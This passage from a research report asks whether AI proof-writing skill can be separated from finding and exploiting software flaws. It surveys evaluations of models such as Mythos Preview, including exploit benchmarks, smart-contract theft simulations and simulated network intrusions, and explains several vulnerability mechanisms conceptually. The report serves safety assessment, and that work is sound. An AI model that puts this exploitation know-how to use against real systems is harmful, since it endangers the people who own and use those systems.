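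Results also vary greatly between projects. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that the model found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a very carefully checked tool for transferring data, while Firefox's developers fixed 271 vulnerabilities it found. As with AlphaProof Code and Signal, a low count may mean only that few bugs remained.

### Can small models do the same?

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fort claimed in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of Mythos Preview's published analysis. Fort's company, AISLE, sells an AI bug-finding system and argues that the system around the model matters more than the model.

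The first test used a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, in which a function copies data from the network into a block of memory without checking its length. Fort gave the function to eight models and explained where the data came from. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Seven of them calculated that the block had 96 bytes left. The correct figure, according to the published analysis of the flaw, is 88, which only DeepSeek R1 gave. The seven could still find the bug with the wrong figure because a long enough message overflows the block either way, but a proof that messages of up to 96 bytes are safe would have been wrong.

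The second test used the serious OpenBSD flaw. OpenBSD compares certain 32-bit numbers by subtracting one from the other. If an attacker sends a number about 2^31 away from the expected range, two comparisons that should contradict each other are both true, and the system crashes. Only one of the eight models explained the flaw in full, even though the prompt pointed to the comparisons and mentioned that the numbers could wrap around.

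Fort's models did not have to search an operating system for the right function, and they did not build working exploits. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep tested five larger models, instructing them only to find the vulnerability in a file. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that none of them found either flaw when given the whole file. But the outcome depends heavily on the set-up. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that two of the same models did better. Claude Opus 4.6 found both flaws and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD one, though neither fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw.

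AISLE then built a simple scanner that runs cheap models over entire operating-system kernels. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw without anyone selecting the function first. According to clearbluejar, who tested the scanner independently, one small model succeeded in two of three trials, but AISLE did not state how much code each model had scanned. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that AISLE does not claim the scanner detected the OpenBSD flaw without a preselected function.

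At a reader's suggestion, Fort ran the test that matters most for separability, giving six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. All six had found the flaw in the original every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repaired version as safe in all three runs. Qwen3 32B did so in two. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a vulnerability in all three, with false arguments about how the repair could fail.

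These models were good at recognising a dangerous pattern but poor at recognising when a check had made it safe, which is the part of the task that verification requires. Their perfect score on the original function is also less impressive as a result, because a model that calls everything vulnerable will never miss a flaw. Such a model could still be useful in a system like Revelio, which would discard a false alarm when the input meant to trigger the flaw failed.

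### A verified library under attack

A bug finder can succeed even when the software comes with a proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and needed little human guidance.

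kirancodes then gave the code to another Claude agent and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. He first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent started 16 fuzzers, used several other testing tools and wrote 48 test files based on past flaws in zlib. The fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times.

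They found no memory flaw in the verified code. This is probably due more to Lean than to the main theorem. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send any file. Lean is designed to prevent invalid memory accesses in ordinary code, whatever the input. The agent also credited Lean's type system.

The agent did find a way to crash lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and has no proofs. The parser used the size given in the header without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes crashed the program by making it request more memory than the computer had.

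The buffer overflow was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It stores this sum in 64 bits, so if a ZIP file gives a size of 2^64 − 1, the sum of 2^64 + 23 wraps to 23. The runtime then gets a 23-byte block and tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into it. The faulty length check earlier in this report had the same mistake, but this one was in code that every Lean proof assumes is correct. The release notes for Lean (2026) list a fix on 14 April that makes such requests fail with an out-of-memory error.

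Other bug hunters have also found flaws in the parts of a program that a guarantee doesn't cover. kirancodes recalls a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. They found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but did find some in the unverified part that first reads the program. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found an out-of-bounds write in software for running virtual machines, even though the software was written in a memory-safe language. Such languages exempt some operations from their usual checks because software that controls hardware has to handle memory directly, and the flaw was in one of those operations. As with the Signal proofs, an attacker can use a list of what a proof assumes to decide where to look.

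### Which way the dependence runs

The best evidence that finding vulnerabilities doesn't require skill at proof comes from fuzzers and from the small models that couldn't recognise a repaired function. Mythos Preview and the Claude agent that attacked lean-zip are weaker evidence, because general models may also be good provers. Claude both wrote the proofs for lean-zip and found the flaw beneath them. Still, neither system had to prove anything to find its bugs.

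Sanitizers can't detect logic bugs such as the double refund, so Hou and colleagues left them out of Revelio. Finding these bugs does require a specification, which is part of a verifier's work, but it doesn't require a proof.

Therefore, if either skill depends on the other, verification must depend on discovery. This is less convenient for guaranteed safe AI, which relies on the prover, than the reverse would be.

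## From a known bug to a working exploit

A prover that works well on existing code will produce failing inputs as well as proofs. How dangerous these inputs are depends on how much work it takes to turn one into an attack. Security researchers call an input that demonstrates a flaw a proof of concept. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable. An attacker may still be unable to do any harm with it.

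### What the attacker has to add

In the function with 16 slots, the message with n = 17 writes one byte past the end. A prover can stop there, because the code violates the specification and one extra line repairs it. An attacker still has to control what the extra byte does, and that depends on what the program stores after the block. If that space is unused, nothing happens. If it holds part of an address, the program will probably crash. If it records whether the sender has logged in, the right byte lets the attacker in without a password. The specification doesn't distinguish between these cases, because all three are the same violation of memory safety. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build an exploit from the FFmpeg flaw, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes.

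The attacker must also get past the defences that compilers and operating systems add. One such defence puts parts of a program at random locations in memory. Suppose an attack depends on knowing which of 256 locations holds a piece of data, and every wrong guess crashes the server. If the administrator steps in after three crashes, the attack works about 1.2% of the time. A second flaw that reveals the location would remove the need to guess. Cloudflare, an internet company that tested Mythos Preview, notes that real attacks rarely use only one bug. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which the model combined two, three or four vulnerabilities to take over a Linux computer on which it already had an ordinary account. Completing a proof would also expose each of these vulnerabilities, if the specification covers them, because each one blocks the proof, but it wouldn't require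 working out how to combine them.

Defences can also prevent a known bug from being exploited. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them.

Reliability matters a great deal to attackers, who may get only one attempt. It hardly matters in verification, because a single failing run refutes a claim of safety even if the same input does nothing on the next thousand runs. Cheng and colleagues describe a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that a human expert had considered and dismissed as too complex.

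Finally, exploits depend on the target's environment. Carlini and colleagues expect that recompiling the Linux kernel with different settings would break the exploits they describe. The environment can also help the attacker. They might have judged the FreeBSD flaw unexploitable from the source code alone, because a standard defence usually catches that kind of overflow. They discovered that the compiler had left this defence out of the vulnerable function only by trying to exploit the flaw. By contrast, a proof about source code holds for every build that matches its assumptions, provided the compiler is correct.

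### Anthropic's Firefox test

An experimenter can measure exploitation separately from discovery by giving every model the same bugs. Anthropic did this with the browser Firefox. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes the set-up. Each model receives 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 discovered, together with Firefox's JavaScript engine. It has to make the engine copy a secret to another folder, which JavaScript alone can't do. Each model gets five trials per category, or 250 in total.

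Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts at an earlier version of the task. A difference in bug-finding ability can't explain the gap, since Opus 4.6 had found the bugs itself.

Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own models, and the test was easier than attacking a real browser. The model didn't have to find the crashes, and Anthropic left out several defences, including the browser's sandbox, which stops someone who takes over the engine from reaching the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also helped build an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, but they withheld the details because the flaws hadn't yet been fixed.

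Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, whichever category the trial started from. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. It exploited four different bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, did better without the two bugs than with them. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet could recognise them as the best candidates but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the others more deeply once they were gone. Choosing a promising bug and building an exploit from it are therefore partly separate skills. A prover has little reason to practise either, because it has to deal with every bug, not just the promising ones.

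Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, researchers outside Anthropic, built a similar test called ExploitBench. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, keeps the usual defences on and shows the model the repair for each flaw. It scores 16 steps, from reaching the flaw to running the attacker's own code. Cheng and colleagues report that all the models could trigger the flaws. But in the standard set-up, only Mythos Preview ran its own code, which it did for 21 of the 41. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and Lee and Brumley verified the results.

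Brumley also co-wrote *AEG*, which is consistent with ExploitBench. A counterexample to the property that *AEG* checks is already an exploit, while a crash is near the bottom of ExploitBench's 16 steps.

### The crash-severity ladder

In another of Anthropic's tests, the model also has to find the bug. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over which instructions the processor runs next).

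Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2 and a few in tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets. It found a little over twice as many minor crashes (tiers 1 and 2) as either older model and more than ten times as many serious ones (tiers 3 to 5).

Opus 4.6 is therefore a clear example of a model that is good at finding bugs but bad at exploiting them. A general model can have one skill without much of the other, at least for a while. Only a month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

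The comparison is cleaner for later models. For its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used about 830 entry points that it already knew had crashing inputs. The models had to find flaws without clues. The last column shows results from the Firefox test.

| Model | Trials with at least a crash | Full control (tier 5) | Firefox exploits in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
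| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |

The three models found flaws equally often, but Mythos 5.1 gained full control about four times as often as Opus 5. However, the 80% discovery rate may be close to the highest anyone could achieve on these entry points. If so, the test could not detect a difference in the models' ability to find flaws.

Even Mythos 5.1 gained full control of only about 2% of the targets, although it almost always succeeded in the Firefox test. In that test, it could choose the best of many crashes. A JavaScript engine also runs whatever program an attacker writes, which gives the attacker much more influence over memory than a single damaged image would. Most bugs in ordinary libraries give an attacker far less influence.

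### Epoch's case for judging the skills apart

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating discovery with exploitation, since an attacker needs both and the evidence for each is different. Mythos Preview scores well above the earlier trend on benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation. On all the public discovery benchmarks Epoch AI found, strong models were already close to the maximum score.

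The main evidence on discovery was the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations published, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might also have found many of these vulnerabilities in a search that large. Mythos Preview found little in curl, which may be because the maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. It also made four false reports there, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

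Epoch AI concludes that the model made a clear leap in exploiting vulnerabilities, but that a leap in finding them is uncertain. By contrast, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities as the model's most significant advance.

The severity ladder supports a version of Epoch AI's view. Mythos Preview found more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 with one run per entry point, so more searching can't fully explain the gain in discovery, though each run may have cost more. The gain in exploitation was much larger.

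Learning to exploit flaws may also make an AI bug finder better at reporting them. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build an exploit to check that a suspected flaw is real. A prover has less need to write exploits, because it can check a failing input by running the program.

### When the failing run is the theft

Exploiting a bug takes few of these extra steps in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. Suppose a contract lets people deposit, transfer and withdraw coins. To transfer x coins, it reads the sender's and receiver's balances, checks that the sender has at least x, stores the sender's balance minus x, and then stores the receiver's balance plus x. This works unless the sender and receiver are the same person. If Mallory has 5 coins and transfers 5 to herself,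 the contract reads her balance as 5 both times, sets it to 0, and then sets it to 10.

The specification is that no one can withdraw more than they own. A prover that fails to prove this could return a counterexample in which Mallory deposits 5 coins, transfers 5 to herself and withdraws 10. If the contract holds enough of other people's money, those three transactions are enough to steal 5 coins. The attacker has no memory layout to guess, the contract behaves the same way on every computer, and the attacker can test the transactions on a copy of the blockchain first.

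Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a system called A1 that gives a general language model tools to read a contract's code, inspect its balances and run a proposed attack on a copy of the blockchain from a past date. An attack succeeds if the attacker ends with more money than they started with. After a failure, A1 feeds back what went wrong and the model can try again, up to five attempts in all. Gervais and Zhou tested six models twice each on 36 past incidents, and at least one run succeeded on 26 of them. The successful attacks could have taken at most $9.33 million in total, of which $8.59 million came from a single incident. Five of the 26 yielded almost nothing.

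On 27 of the incidents, A1 had a success rate of 63% and the fuzzer ItyFuzz had 37%. A fuzzer works without any understanding of theft or of the contract, so ItyFuzz's results show how little an attacker has to add after finding a failing sequence of transactions.

An incident from 2023 shows that exploiting a bug can take more steps than proving it exists. A contract let anyone make themselves its owner, and an owner could create new tokens. A proof of the bug would only have needed to show that a stranger could become the owner, but A1 also had to create tokens and sell them. In its first attempt, it tried to create tokens without permission and failed. In the second, it took ownership but couldn't find a market for the tokens. In the third, it exchanged them through another contract for currency worth about $3,900.

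The models may have remembered some of the incidents, since only three of the 26 took place after June 2024, the earliest training cut-off the paper lists. A later test makes memory a less likely explanation. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contract exploits reported after the training data of all the tested models ended, and Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 in simulation, taking about $35 million in simulated funds.

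Attacks of this kind are also cheap. If one contract in 1,000 has a suitable flaw, scanning 1,000 with A1's most expensive model, at $3.59 each, costs about $3,600. The model succeeds about 54% of the time, so each successful exploit costs about $6,600. In Gervais and Zhou's own simulation, attackers break even when a flaw is worth about $6,000, while defenders need about $60,000. This tenfold gap would arise if defenders were paid a tenth of the money at risk for reporting a flaw.

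Anyone who distributes a prover for smart contracts should therefore assume that its counterexamples are attacks. The same can be true for other software. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found flaws that let people log in without a password or make themselves administrators. If the specification is that only authorised users can log in, a counterexample is an input that lets an unauthorised user in. As provers move from memory safety to properties like those of Signal, turning a counterexample into an attack will take much less work.

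### Taking over a network

Taking over a company's network requires more than an exploit. Attackers have to find the computers on the network, choose a target, use the access they gain to reach the next computer, and recover when an approach fails. This takes planning, persistence and skill with ordinary tools. It may not take a new vulnerability. For example, the practice networks that outside testers used for Anthropic's system card contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords.

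The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Opus 4.6 could therefore complete half the steps of a network attack on average, even though it almost never turned a Firefox crash into an exploit, which suggests that intrusion and exploit writing are separate skills too.

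AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the models initial network access, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. In September, Anthropic still placed the stronger Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyberattack risk tiers, which covers models that need human help with large-scale operations, but said the model was getting closer to the upper tier.

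### Do general agents have these skills anyway?

One objection is that this separation no longer matters, because a general agent now comes with the attacker's extra skills. This is fairly convincing for planning, persistence and tool use, all of which AlphaProof Code's agents needed to complete millions of lines of proof about Signal. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate for software tasks in general, based on data from the research non-profit METR, is 4.2 months. Users don't need much expertise either. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

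The objection is less convincing for writing exploits. Opus 5 scores 160.7 and Mythos 5 scores 159.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The two models also find crashes equally often. Yet Mythos 5 wrote 221 exploits in the Firefox test, while Opus 5 wrote 131. Neither general ability nor skill at finding bugs predicts this gap, so a developer who wants to know how well a prover can write exploits has to test that directly. Even so, a model that succeeds in half of such trials is not safe to give to everyone.

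The objection also applies only to general agents. A system trained only to write proofs would need persistence to finish a long one, but it would not need to use stolen passwords or escape a browser's sandbox.

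## Whether the two skills rise together in language models

A prover may acquire the attacker's extra skills even if it doesn't need them, because language models often get better at tasks that nobody trained them for. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence from trained models, since analysing the tasks can't show it.

### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute its skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made it better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities. The same improvements would also help a model write proofs. On this account, a developer who improved a general model so that it wrote better proofs would unintentionally make it better at attacking software too.

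The word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that training taught the skill indirectly. A model that practises fixing faulty programs learns a great deal about how programs fail, even if no exercise mentions an attack, and outsiders can't check what Anthropic used for training. Repairing a vulnerability is also much easier than proving the repair correct. Heelan's first repair of the Linux flaw looked reasonable but didn't work.

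General improvement can't be the whole explanation either, because it doesn't account for the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in the Firefox test.

### A coding agent against specialised provers

General models have also overtaken systems built only to write proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7, a coding agent with no special preparation for theorem proving. They took existing libraries of machine-checked proofs and deleted each lemma's proof but kept its statement. The agent had to write a new proof without internet access. Their software, Aria, ran each attempt through the proof assistant, returned any error message to the agent and allowed up to 30 retries. It also rejected attempts that dropped or altered the lemma.

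Most of the lemmas came from Iris, a library for separation logic, which is a method of reasoning about programs that share memory. If two tasks run at the same time, and one uses only slots 0 to 7 of a block of memory while the other uses only slots 8 to 15, separation logic lets a prover verify each task separately, because neither can change the other's slots. The proof is much harder when both tasks need the same slot and have to take turns, because it must cover every order in which they could act.

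| Library | Lemmas attempted | Proved | Proved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, core modules | 4,257 | all | 79.2% |
| RustBelt, on the safety of Rust's standard libraries | 217 | all | 73% |
| reglang, on the theory of regular languages | 318 | all | 75.5% |
| iris-lean, a version of Iris for Lean | 72 | all | 90.3% |

Earlier specialised provers had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their own benchmarks. The only direct comparison is on reglang, which involves neither shared memory nor simultaneous tasks. Earlier provers based on language models had proved barely one lemma in eight there. Kan and colleagues didn't run a specialised prover on Iris, so nobody knows how large the advantage is on that harder material.

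The older systems also used older models, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the agent's freedom to plan its own proofs. The model clearly matters, since open models often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines, while Opus 4.7 completed proofs of over 200 lines. On 40 lemmas with short proofs, the open model Kimi K2.6 eventually did as well as Opus 4.7 but took about seven times as long.

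Opus 4.7 may have seen the original Iris proofs in training, since they have been public for years. Kan and colleagues report that, except in trivial cases, the new proofs differ from the published ones. The 72 iris-lean lemmas are a better test because nobody had written Lean proofs of them before, although proofs of the corresponding results existed in Rocq.

This is good evidence that general coding skill can make a model an excellent prover, but not that learning to prove makes a model good at finding bugs. Every lemma in the study was true and already correctly stated, so the agent never had to determine whether a proof had failed because the code was wrong.

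### From spotting bugs to judging that none remain

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, also looked for joint growth by testing whether better-organised reasoning lets a model that can spot memory bugs recognise programs that have none. Their system, NLForge, produces verdicts without any machine-checked proof.

NLForge starts with the functions that call no others. For each one, the model writes a short summary of what the function needs from its caller and what it does to memory. For a copying routine, the summary might be that the destination must have at least n slots. When the model later reads a function that calls this routine, it uses the summary to check whether the caller guarantees enough slots. It works upwards in this way to the top of the program. For comparison, Li and Song also gave models each whole program in a single prompt.

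They tested three models both ways, each on about 1,230 faulty cases and 1,317 safe ones. Adding up their counts gives these rates:

| Model | Faulty cases caught, single prompt | Faulty cases caught, NLForge | Safe cases recognised, single prompt | Safe cases recognised, NLForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 79.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.3% | 92.1% | 92.0% | 79.0% |
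| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.7% | 90.8% | 62.8% | 72.4% |

(The paper at one point defines a "positive" as a safe case, but its scoring rule and discussion make sense only if a positive is a bug. The table follows that reading.)

For every model, one rate rose and the other fell. Across all three, NLForge caught 86 more bugs and raised 85 more false alarms. Much of the change therefore looks like a shift in how readily a model reports a bug, with little gain in telling faulty code from safe code. But in a group of tests that includes many real-world programs, Qwen caught 77 bugs with NLForge and 41 without it, and raised one false alarm either way. Overall, "safe" verdicts also became somewhat more reliable, with about one in 15 wrong instead of one in 11.

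The verdicts of Sonnet 4.6 with NLForge are still far from guarantees. In a larger comparison, it missed only 4 bugs but raised 354 false alarms. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no mistakes of either kind on the same tests but left 247 cases undecided. So a language model can be excellent at spotting bugs and still be poor at recognising safe code, even when its reasoning is structured like a verifier's.

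### Epoch AI's cyber index

If attack skill came only from general ability, it should rise at about the same pace as other skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the line predicts for seven months later, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The 90% intervals are wide and overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

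A lead like this would show that cyber skill has separated from general skill, as people sometimes claim, only if Mythos Preview were less far ahead in other areas. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to improvements in those other areas. The index also can't show how attack skill relates to verification skill, because only one of its benchmarks concentrates on defence and none involves proving a program correct.

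Epoch AI's data suggest a more useful comparison between two versions of Mythos Preview, which have far more in common than two models from different companies. Some testers used an early development version, which scored close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger at exploitation. If Anthropic tested both on proofs about software, it could see whether proof skill had risen by a similar amount over the same period.

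Comparisons between different companies' models are much harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 did much better than Claude Opus 4.8 on the Vero benchmark. In Hou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 found fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.7 did with one agent, and more than Opus 4.7 did with another. The agent, meaning the software around the model, affected the count at least as much as the model did, so a difference between the verification and vulnerability rankings is only weak evidence that the two skills are separate.

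### Provers built for mathematics

Several start-ups have trained provers on mathematics and then tried them on programs. According to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), Axiom Math's prover learned by analysing mathematical proofs and then scored highly on a standard test of code verification, which AI researchers call transfer learning. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026) gives its score as 187 out of 189 on Verina, a collection of small programming tasks in Lean. That score comes from Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, and the company had not officially published it. Ye et al. (2026), in *VERINA*, had measured a proof success rate of 4.9% for OpenAI's o3, with one attempt per task.

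Axiom's competitor Harmonic ran its own mathematical prover, Aristotle, on the same collection. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved 23. The disproofs make Axiom's figure harder to interpret, because a sound prover can't prove a false statement and so could prove at most 166 of the statements in Harmonic's test. Axiom may have counted disproofs, used a corrected version of the benchmark or let its prover write the programs itself.

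The disproofs matter more for separability than the total. One concerned a program that picks the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle began a proof, then switched to proving the opposite and gave the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2 as a counterexample. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, and Harmonic traces the problem to how the specification orders such ties. A prover built for mathematics can therefore find failing inputs, at least for small programs. Mathematicians need a similar skill because they have to notice when a conjecture is false.

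No specialised prover, including Aristotle and Axiom's prover, appears to have a public cybersecurity score. Such a score would be very useful because it might show whether a system that refutes faulty statements about short Lean programs can also find flaws in a C library.

Some evidence suggests that the step to ordinary C code is large. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 verification conditions, the logical statements that a verifier generates from a program and its specification. For the copying loop at the start of this report, one such statement is that if 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 16 and i < n, then i ≤ 15. The statements in the benchmark average nearly 600 terms, and half come from real C software such as parts of Linux.

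DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover specialised in Lean, solves 55.5% of the problems in a well-known collection of competition mathematics at its first attempt, but it proved only 1.67% of the verification conditions. The best language model in the test proved 2.08% at its first attempt, while Sledgehammer, an automatic tool that uses conventional solvers, proved 18%. More than 24% of the generated Isabelle proofs had syntax errors, such as missing brackets, so many of the models' failures had little to do with understanding programs.

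Xu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by removing hints that programmers had left for the verifier and choosing mostly conditions that existing solvers couldn't prove. Unlike Aria's agent, the models also had no chance to read error messages and correct their proofs. The results come from 2025 models, so a current prover might do far better. Still, they are a reason to doubt that skill at mathematical proof automatically transfers to verifying C, let alone attacking it. Verina is an easier case for transfer because its programs are written in the same language as the mathematical proofs.

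### Verification and hacking as human trades

Among people, proving software correct and breaking into it are largely different trades. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, employed specialists in both for a project on drones and helicopters. According to Brookings, a team used formal methods to produce flight-control software for a helicopter, then invited expert hackers to break into it. The hackers repeatedly tried and failed to gain control, and neither group had to learn the other's trade.

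People can evidently become very good at one skill without mastering the other. But DARPA would have had reason to bring in outsiders even if its own engineers were good hackers, because a system's designers tend to overlook their own mistaken assumptions. Some researchers, including Brumley, also work in both fields.

The comparison applies poorly to language models, because much of the division between human specialists comes from a lack of time. Someone who spends ten years learning to write proofs can't spend the same ten years learning to write exploits. A general model learns from logic textbooks, old bug reports and published attacks in the same training run, and getting better at one subject needn't make it worse at the others. It may also have learned a lot about attacks before anyone starts training it on proofs. A model that learned only from mathematics would be closer to the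 human specialist, but companies usually build provers by further training a general language model.

### The missing experiment

Most of the evidence for joint growth is hard to interpret because a new model usually differs from the one before it in size, training data and length of training all at once. Suppose three successive models prove 20%, 50% and 80% of a set of theorems, and exploit 5%, 30% and 60% of a set of bugs. The scores could have risen together because learning to prove taught the models to exploit, because practice with ordinary code improved both skills, or because the company trained each skill separately.

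Bigger models aren't always better at judging whether programs are correct, either. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether short C programs satisfied a given property, such as memory safety. Half the programs did. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that proved the Iris lemmas, caught 92.0% of the violations and recognised 98.3% of the correct programs. Models from the Mistral family caught only 41% to 51% of the violations, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 675 billion, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B caught 84.1%. Most models tended to call programs correct, whereas the small models that Fort tested on the repaired FreeBSD function had the opposite tendency. In 27% of the missed violations, the model had noticed the bug and then dismissed it.

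Bayer and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the output of a verification tool that follows a program's possible paths while treating the inputs as unknowns. They selected 3,208 records in which the tool had shown that a program was certain to fail, and trained the model on them for about ten minutes. When allowed to reason before answering, the trained model caught 67.3% of the violations, compared with 49.4% for the original model answering directly. Reasoning first didn't help the original model, and training on the same programs without the tool's records made the model worse. The trained model also did better on properties the tool hadn't checked, such as whether a program always finishes.

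The trained model recognised 78.0% of the correct programs, down from 90.7%. Bayer and colleagues attribute the whole drop to answers that ran out of space.

This study comes closest to the experiment needed to test whether the two skills can be separated, and it suggests that training on a verifier's output can improve bug finding. But the records described bugs, so the model was trained on violations and then got better at detecting them. Bayer and colleagues did not test whether it could build an exploit. They also trained on all 34,495 records, including those for programs in which the tool found no fault, and the results got worse. More than half of that set came from analyses the tool never completed, so it is poor evidence about the effect of training on proofs.

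No one seems to have published an experiment that measures a model's skill at finding and exploiting bugs before and after training on proofs alone. Tan (2026) did the training half in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, training open-source models in Dafny with rewards that a verifier can check.

Such a study could work like this:

1. Take one model and test how well it proves unfamiliar programs correct, finds inputs that crash faulty ones, recognises repaired code as safe and builds exploits from known crashes.
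2. Make several identical copies. Train one on proofs about software and another, with the same amount of computing, on ordinary programming.
3. Give every copy the original tests again.

The copy trained on programming is a control, because almost any further training might make a model more persistent or more fluent in code. If the original found 20% of the crashes, the copy trained on proofs 35%, and the copy trained on programming 34%, then training on proofs would have helped almost no more than training on programming did.

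The researchers would also have to decide whether to include false statements in the training. If every program is correct and every statement true, as in the Aria tests, looking for bugs never earns the model a reward. If some programs are faulty and the training rewards disproofs, the model has to learn to find failing inputs. Training one copy of the model each way would show how much of any gain in bug finding comes from proving and how much from refuting. The copy that practised refuting would probably gain the most. Exploitation would probably improve less in both copies, because neither kind of exercise requires making a crash useful to an attacker.

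If the study used a small open model, the model might fail to build a single exploit before or after training, which could hide a real improvement. Only a few companies can retrain models that already write exploits reliably. Researchers elsewhere could use a graded test such as ExploitBench, which would show partial progress.

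## Whether training, access rules or a narrow interface can separate them

A developer who wants to distribute a prover without distributing an attack tool can change the model's training, restrict which requests it answers and for whom, or limit what it returns. A thief who copies the model can bypass the last two measures, so training would be the most valuable if it worked.

### Training a model to be worse at attack

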